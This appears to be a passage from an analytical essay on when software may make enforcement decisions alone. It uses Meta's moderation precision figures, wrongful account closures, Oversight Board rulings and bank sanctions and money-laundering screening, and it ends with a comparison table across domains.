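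Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also describes the mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, a small share because users had posted hundreds of billions of items. Any given post therefore has a tiny chance of being removed by mistake, but roughly one in ten removals is wrong. The one-in-ten figure is more useful for deciding whether removals need a person.

Average precision can hide much worse results in particular policy areas. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items of violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam items with 92% precision and 8 million items of violence and incitement with 60% precision, overall precision would be 91%, even though 3.2 million of the 8 million removals for violence and incitement would be wrong. Meta measures precision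 separately for each kind of harm to estimate its mistakes, so it could publish those figures. They would be far more useful than the average to anyone deciding whether software may remove political speech without human review.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label samples of removed content by checking them against the rules. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties. Precision therefore measures how well removals match Meta's reading of its own rules. This is a reasonable standard, since Meta writes the rules, but its reading can change. When nudity and graphic content appeared to increase in 2025, Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples.

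A system can also achieve high precision by removing only the obvious cases. Social Media Today makes this point about the 2025 figures, noting that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. Readers need to consider precision alongside prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. In the first half of 2026, prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. The prevalence of adult content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

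Some of the fall in adult content prevalence may come from a new way of measuring it. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

The same March report mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. At the previous quarter's rate, one day of this would add more than half a million wrongful removals. A quarterly average would barely show a one-day spike, so a team needs daily alarms as well as audits.

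Users give feedback on removals in large numbers. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that people in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and that the platforms overturned about 30%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) also reports almost 50 million reversals. These figures cover many platforms and only the decisions people chose to contest, so 30% is not an error rate. They do show that platforms can correct removals on a very large scale. Restoring a post can fully undo the harm of removing it, as with a holiday photo, but a news post restored a week later has lost most of its readers.

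Automatic removal is defensible for spam and other areas where audits show high precision. It is harder to defend for hate speech, where trained reviewers often disagree and no later event shows who was right.

### Closing an account

Closing an account does far more harm than removing a post. Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that small business owners can lose their livelihood, and that other users can lose their contacts and all their photos. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

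Meta's precision figures describe pieces of content, and no one can work out from them how often the company closes accounts by mistake, because it closes accounts in two ways. Most violations lead to a strike, and an account that collects enough strikes loses access. Meta can also close an account after a single violation of the kinds it considers worst, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

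Strikes give some protection against random errors. If an account closes after five strikes and each strike has an independent 9% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 6 in a million. If one violation is enough to close an account, a 9% error rate for violations would mean a 9% error rate for closures. Errors can also cluster. When a thief takes over an account and posts banned material, every strike may be technically correct, but the owner still loses the account unfairly.

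The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation from July. It describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then closed them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, lost accounts with nearly a million followers for alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and allowed no further review. According to Notebookcheck, it never told her which post was the problem.

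More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta's spokesman said its newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised with the company.

That reply answers part of the complaint, because if older tools closed the accounts, the cases aren't evidence that the newer ones are worse. But a 13% reduction is modest at this scale. Applied to all the wrongful removals of late 2025, it would still leave about 46 million a quarter. The comparison also doesn't separate posts from accounts or show whether people can get a mistake corrected.

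Meta's account of its appeals is hard to reconcile with what users describe. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that people handle. But SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, describes how Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. After that, she could reach only chatbots.

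Both versions could be true if a person glanced at the case and approved the closure, or if software rejected the appeal before it counted as one. Either way, the user got no real review. These stories come from people who complained publicly, so they can't show how common the problem is. Meta could find out by having independent reviewers check a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

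The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says that language models have replaced about half of human moderation requests at Meta and that the company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. An insider said the models still remove harmless content and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may repeat reviewers' common mistakes. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The company says it tests every model against its most experienced reviewers before deployment. It would need to repeat those tests for Muse Spark because the results for Gemini don't carry over.

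Making accounts easier to recover could also make them easier to steal. In May, according to The Next Web, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. As with a blocked card, the appeal process should ask for evidence a thief would struggle to produce, and trained people should check that evidence when the account is valuable.

#### The Oversight Board's criticism

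The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close the account, but criticised how the company handles accounts in general.

The system had failed both by leaving threats up and by wrongly disabling accounts. Meta did not review the two threats promptly and found them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have had no way to get the threats removed. Most of the more than 750 public comments came from users who said they didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing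 like it.

The Oversight Board also objected to the lack of milder penalties. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty is a ban on live broadcasts. Meta had imposed this ban on the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, though the threats were in ordinary posts. Many users never broadcast live, and those with fewer than 1,000 followers can't. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period, which would stop harmful posts while leaving the owner's photos and contacts intact. Like the temporary holds described earlier, this would also make a false block much less harmful.

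The Board wrote that running an appeal through the same automated process again is not an effective review. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and people to review borderline cases first, especially when a single violation can close an account. Because the case was a pilot, Meta has no duty to adopt these principles. On 2 December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a further case, about an Instagram account with fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

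Outside reviewers often can't check account closures because they don't get the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, though its decisions aren't binding. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content the centre needs. Meta provided relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%, according to MyJoyOnline.

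Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell, many for entirely legitimate reasons, so it could not have a person review every closure. But it could reserve human review for long-standing accounts. If Meta closes 2 billion accounts a year and one in 1,000 is long-standing (both figures are invented), about 200 full-time reviewers could handle the resulting 2 million cases at ten minutes each. Software could immediately suspend a long-standing account that looked dangerous, and a person could decide whether to close it permanently.

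### Money laundering and sanctions

Banks screen payments against lists of people and companies under sanctions and look for patterns that suggest money laundering, such as many cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Both tasks involve enormous volumes and detailed rules, and they would score as well as card payments on a checklist of structure and repetition.

Sanctions screening has an extremely low base rate. Suppose a bank screens 10 million payments a month, ten of which involve someone on a sanctions list, and its software flags 0.5% of payments because a name looks similar. Even if the software catches all ten, it flags about 50,000 payments, and only one flag in 5,000 is correct. At three minutes per flag, staff would spend 2,500 hours a month checking them.

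Software could clear most of these alerts by comparing dates of birth or addresses, but it is difficult to show that this is safe. To be confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 cleared alerts is a real match, the bank would need to audit about 300,000 of them without finding one. If the software clears 45,000 alerts a month, that means checking every cleared alert by hand for nearly seven months. The bank can test the software faster by planting altered versions of listed names. If the software catches all 300 planted names, its miss rate for names like those is probably below 1%, though it might still miss kinds of alteration that the bank didn't test.

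Money laundering is harder because the bank rarely learns the truth. A person who compares a passport with a sanctions list can usually settle whether the customer is the one on the list, but it may take a criminal investigation to establish whether a series of deposits came from drug sales or a busy restaurant. When a bank suspects laundering, it files a report with the authorities, who seldom tell it the outcome. In many countries the bank also isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't supply an explanation.

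Without feedback, processing more payments does not help a bank measure the precision of its flags. Suppose clear rules flag 600,000 of a bank's 120 million payments in a year, and the bank hears nothing back about any of them. The precision of those flags could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and another year's 120 million payments would not narrow the range. If the authorities instead told the bank whether each of 200 randomly chosen payments had been flagged correctly, the bank could estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points.

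If a bank uses its own reports as labels, a model trained on them can reproduce past decisions very accurately and still miss the offenders nobody caught, as with the couriers in *Argo-Bench*.

The penalties push banks towards blocking. Under US sanctions law, a bank can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know that a payment was prohibited. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over weak controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that wrongly closes an honest customer's account usually loses only that customer's business.

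Under the cost formula, a bank that expects a false allow to cost it $1,000,000 and a false block to cost it $20 should block whenever the chance of harm is above 0.002%. If it also counted a loss of $2,000 to a customer who can't receive wages or pay rent, the threshold would be 100 times higher, at 0.2%. Some banks go further and drop whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking.

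Software is still useful for clearing obvious mismatches, ranking alerts and holding a payment briefly while someone looks at it. A person should decide whether to close an account or keep money frozen, and that person needs facts the software lacked, such as the customer's invoices. Even then, the bank won't know how often its staff are right unless the authorities start telling it how cases turned out.

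### The domains compared

The table lists social media posts and accounts separately, as it does sanctions and money laundering, because the right degree of automation differs within each pair. Severity refers to the more serious of the two errors unless otherwise noted.

| Decision | Structured | Repeated | Measurable outcomes | Feedback | Severity of an error | What software can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
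| Card payment | Yes | Yes | Mostly, through disputes | Weeks to months, and none for blocked payments | Low, usually reversible | Allow and block, with some blocked payments released at random |
| Email and malware | Mostly | Yes, but attackers adapt | Yes for malware, partly for spam | Fast, and possible for blocked items | Low for spam, high for malware | Deliver and quarantine, but not delete doubtful items |
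| Consumer loan | Yes | Yes | Only for approved applicants | Months to years | Moderate to high for the applicant | Approve small loans |
| Removing a post | Depends on the rule | Yes | By reviewers' verdicts | Fast, through audits and appeals | Usually low | Remove content in areas with high audited precision |
| Closing an account | Partly | Yes, but established accounts vary | Poorly, without independent audits | Weak where appeals get no real review | High, sometimes irreversible | Close new spam accounts and suspend others temporarily |
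| Sanctions match | Mostly | Yes, but real matches are very rare | Usually, by checking identity | Good for alerts, poor for missed matches | High in both directions | Clear obvious mismatches and hold payments briefly |
| Suspected money laundering | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Almost none | High in both directions | Rank alerts for a person |
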